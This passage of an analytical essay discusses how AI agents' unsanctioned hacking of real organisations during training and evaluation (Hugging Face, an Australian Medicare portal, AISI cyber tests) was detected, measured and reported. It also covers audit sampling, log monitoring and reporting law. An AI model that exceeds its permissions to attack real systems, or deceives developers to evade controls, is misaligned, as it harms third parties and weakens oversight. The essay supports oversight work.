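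Outside reviewers could examine only part of this history. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look at events between 7 and 13 July. Their 91-page analysis does not cover the warnings in May and June or OpenAI's response, so the public depends on OpenAI's own account of those.

The Medicare portal is a worse case for detection, because the victim noticed nothing. An OpenAI agent gained access on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI's email reached the government on 10 September, 84 days after the American date and 83 after the Australian one. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from government documents, and its dates allow a rough division:

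- OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach.
- It then took at least 29 days to report it. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts".
- Another nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it.

OpenAI had sent the email to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and classified the incident as low impact. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also wanted to know why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

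Anthropic's disclosure also came late. According to the Anadolu Agency, the company announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened.

These cases are too few to establish a typical detection time. They also exclude breaches that nobody has found, and breaches that are easy to detect enter the record sooner, so the average detection time for known cases is probably too short. That average could rise as companies get better at searching, because they would then find old incidents like the Medicare access.

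Detection seems to be getting faster at OpenAI. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company now monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, and that the system flagged a September breach within 15 minutes. This is one success, reported by the company that built the system, and it does not show how many breaches the system misses.

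### What 122 test runs can and cannot measure

The UK AISI's *Incident Report* includes the number of runs without a problem, which developers' reports usually lack. It describes a single cyber evaluation of seven models, which the institute ran 122 times in July 2026. In 10 of these runs, the institute found a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations.

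| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI detected the behaviour three days after it began, through general security monitoring, and stopped the runs within an hour. It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. An outside software maintainer caught the most serious attempt, and AISI found no resulting harm.

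About 8 percent of all runs contained an unsanctioned action, as did about 21 percent of the Mythos 5 runs. If the Mythos 5 runs had been independent, the model's true rate under these conditions would probably lie between 10 and 36 percent. The true uncertainty is larger because one agent left material online that later agents found and used, and much of the recorded behaviour came from a single sustained line of activity. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs combined, but that result is still compatible with a rate of nearly 7 percent.

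These figures do not measure how often the products that customers use would overstep, because AISI ran the evaluation with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off, as it usually did in cyber tests. It also had not told the agents to leave real people alone. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. However, agents also overstepped when their instructions were correct.

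To get a deployment rate, someone would have to measure behaviour across the tasks people actually give the model, with the usual safeguards on:

deployment rate = sum over all kinds of task of (share of use × violation rate on that kind of task)

AISI measured one kind of task, which probably accounts for a tiny share of ordinary use, in a configuration that ordinary users can't get. We also can't simply adjust the 8 percent figure for safeguards. On another cyber test, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The same reduction would bring 8 percent below 0.1 percent, but it comes from other tests and partly other models, and a determined user would try to get around the safeguards.

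The test shows that the behaviour is possible, and AISI could repeat it under fixed conditions to see whether newer models do better. It is relevant even though deployment conditions differ. The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents also happened during internal training or evaluation, where developers often work without the full safeguards of a public product. AISI's conditions are more representative of those settings than of deployment, though they are still not a random sample.

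Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI and a second independent tester disclosed further cases on the same day. In all these cases, the testers ran the models themselves, so they could search their own logs without asking the developers.

### Why a dozen developers are too few to sample

Random inspection works for pallets partly because there are so many of them. There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, depending on the definition. Suppose auditors examine twelve and find no violations. At 95 percent confidence, the violation rate could still be as high as:

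1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22 percent

This assumes that the audits missed nothing and that the twelve firms were a random sample. If the audits detected only half of all violations, the limit would be 44 percent. If they could not detect deliberate concealment at all, they would provide no limit on its rate.

Twelve audits of twelve developers are a census for the period they cover, so if the audits missed nothing, no developer was in violation during that period. But regulators mostly want to know about next year, when the developers will have new models and new staff. For that purpose, this year's results are a small sample of what these companies might do.

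More years of audits would lower the limit slowly. Reaching 1 percent would take 299 clean results, or about 25 years of annual audits of twelve developers. Even then, a company's results in successive years are not independent, and its practices in 2026 would be weak evidence of its practices in 2051.

### Better things to sample

Each year a developer carries out many training runs, makes many decisions and releases, and has AI agents that take an enormous number of actions. An auditor can sample any of these instead of sampling companies, but each type requires different access.

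| Unit | Example of a violation | Access the auditor needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | A release without the promised safeguards | A full list of releases and settings, test reports, and a way to check which version customers receive | There may be few each year |
| Training runs | A run without the promised monitoring | Computing records for all the developer's chips, and the logs of selected runs | A hidden run will be missing from the list |
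| Safety decisions | An approval that broke the company's own policy | Minutes, internal messages and interviews | Staff may not have written the decision down |
| Logged agent actions | An agent using a system without permission | Complete logs that the company cannot alter, with protection for customer data | Violations are rare and come in clusters |

Safety decisions are probably the best place to start, because a company may make only a few hundred a year, a person can read the files, and careless violations may be common enough to turn up in a modest sample. Brundage and colleagues want periodic deep reviews of slow-changing matters such as safety culture, continuous automated monitoring of fast-changing software, and a new review after any serious incident.

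Agent logs provide far more data, but random sampling alone is a poor way to find rare events in them. Suppose a developer's agents perform 100 million tasks a month and violate their permissions in one task per million, or 100 times a month. A random sample of 3,000 tasks has only a 0.3 percent chance of including at least one violation. If the sample contains none, the violation rate is probably below 0.1 percent, but a rate just under that would still mean nearly 100,000 violations a month.

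The auditor should also sample whole tasks and not single actions, because an agent that breaks one rule is likely to break others in the same task. Suppose the sample contains n actions, with m from each task, and ρ measures how alike actions from the same task are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for complete similarity. Then its effective size is roughly:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If an auditor samples 30,000 actions, 100 from each task, and the correlation between actions within a task is ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is about 2,750. An auditor who cited 30,000 clean actions would overstate the evidence more than tenfold.

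A developer can use AI to screen every task, as OpenAI does. If the screening tool detected 90 percent of violations and wrongly flagged one innocent task in 10,000, it would catch 90 of the 100 violations in the example and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about ten full-time employees. A frontier developer could afford this, but it would still be counting only the violations caught, because nobody would know that the tool had missed ten.

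An auditor could estimate the share of violations the tool misses by planting known violations in the logs without telling the developer which ones. If the tool caught 90 out of 100 planted cases, its true detection rate for that kind of case would probably be between 82 and 95 percent. It might do much worse on behaviour that nobody had thought to plant. Planted cases, combined with a modest random sample for more common violations, would come much closer to the random monitoring at the border than anything developers publish now.

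### What the reporting laws have produced

Reporting channels set up by law have so far given the public very little information. California's SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports from public records requests, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027.

The summary may also omit many of the cases people want to read about. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Medicare access is not known to have harmed any patient, so it may well fall outside the definition. A narrow definition spares officials many trivial reports, but it also excludes most near misses, which are better for learning because they are far more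 numerous than disasters.

The EU's AI Act does not require the AI Office to publish the incident reports it receives. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the number of incidents, which suggests that it did not have a full count from the reports it already had.

The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* reports that Australia had no special channel for AI incidents and that its government has begun a rapid review of possible notification duties. The government has still released one of the most detailed public records of how an incident was handled. On 23 November, a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. They cover a single incident and mostly concern the government's response, but they show communication failures that a polished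 company report would probably leave out.

Reporting deadlines usually begin when the developer discovers an incident. If OpenAI had been required to tell Australia within 72 hours of discovering the breach, and had discovered it on 12 August, the government would have known by 15 August. That would have cut the government's wait from 83 days to 57. A shorter deadline can't reduce the time before discovery. To do that, the law would have to require monitoring or searches of old logs.

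### Proposals for a shared record

OpenAI has said it wants to develop more objective criteria for disclosure with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. It is also working on a proposal for reporting safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government. At present, a company with six published cases may be more dangerous than one with none, or it may just be more honest about its incidents. If developers used the same definitions, one could at least compare the kinds of incidents they find.

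A common incident report form should describe the event and give the model version, the setting, the safeguards that were on, who found the problem, and the dates of the event, its discovery and each notification. Most importantly, it should state how many runs the company searched and how the company chose them, because a count of three cases is far more informative when readers know it came from a random sample of 10,000 runs.

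Aviation offers a model for reporting near misses in AI. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others, removed the names and published the lessons. The aviation regulator generally does not punish people for an unintentional violation if they report it to NASA within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA warns that because the reports are voluntary, they can't be used to calculate how common a problem is. An AI version would be useful for discovering new kinds of failure, but regulators would still need random samples to measure how common each kind is.

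Removing names from reports would protect organisations much less well in AI than it protects pilots in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but only a few companies could have trained a model with a particular capability, and readers would often guess which one did. Reports could also expose an organisation whose security hole is still open, or help attackers. A regulator could receive the full report at once and publish a shorter one after the affected organisations had fixed the problem. The regulator would need to set a fixed publication date, because the victim may also prefer silence. When Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach, its security chief wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent.

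The more serious objection is that a duty to report can discourage companies from looking for incidents. A developer that deleted its logs early would have fewer incidents to explain. OpenAI's searches have brought it a large bill, public condemnation and an Australian inquiry into whether anyone broke the law. Alabama's attorney general also subpoenaed OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

A company can have a financial incentive not to look for incidents. Suppose an incident costs it $5 million in penalties and bad publicity if it reports the incident, and $20 million if an outsider finds it first. If outsiders find one incident in ten, an unreported incident costs only $2 million on average, so the company does better not to look. If the law reduced the cost of a prompt, honest report to $1 million, the company would gain by looking as long as the search cost less than $1 million per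 incident. Raising the chance of outside discovery to 30 percent would have a similar effect, since an unreported incident would then cost $6 million on average.

Lawmakers could reduce the fine when a company reports its own incident, but this leniency should not reduce what the company owes victims, or they would lose compensation because it came forward. Lawmakers could also penalise companies that fail to keep logs. If an outside body chose which runs to search, the company would have less control over how many incidents it finds, and a search that found none would be more credible.
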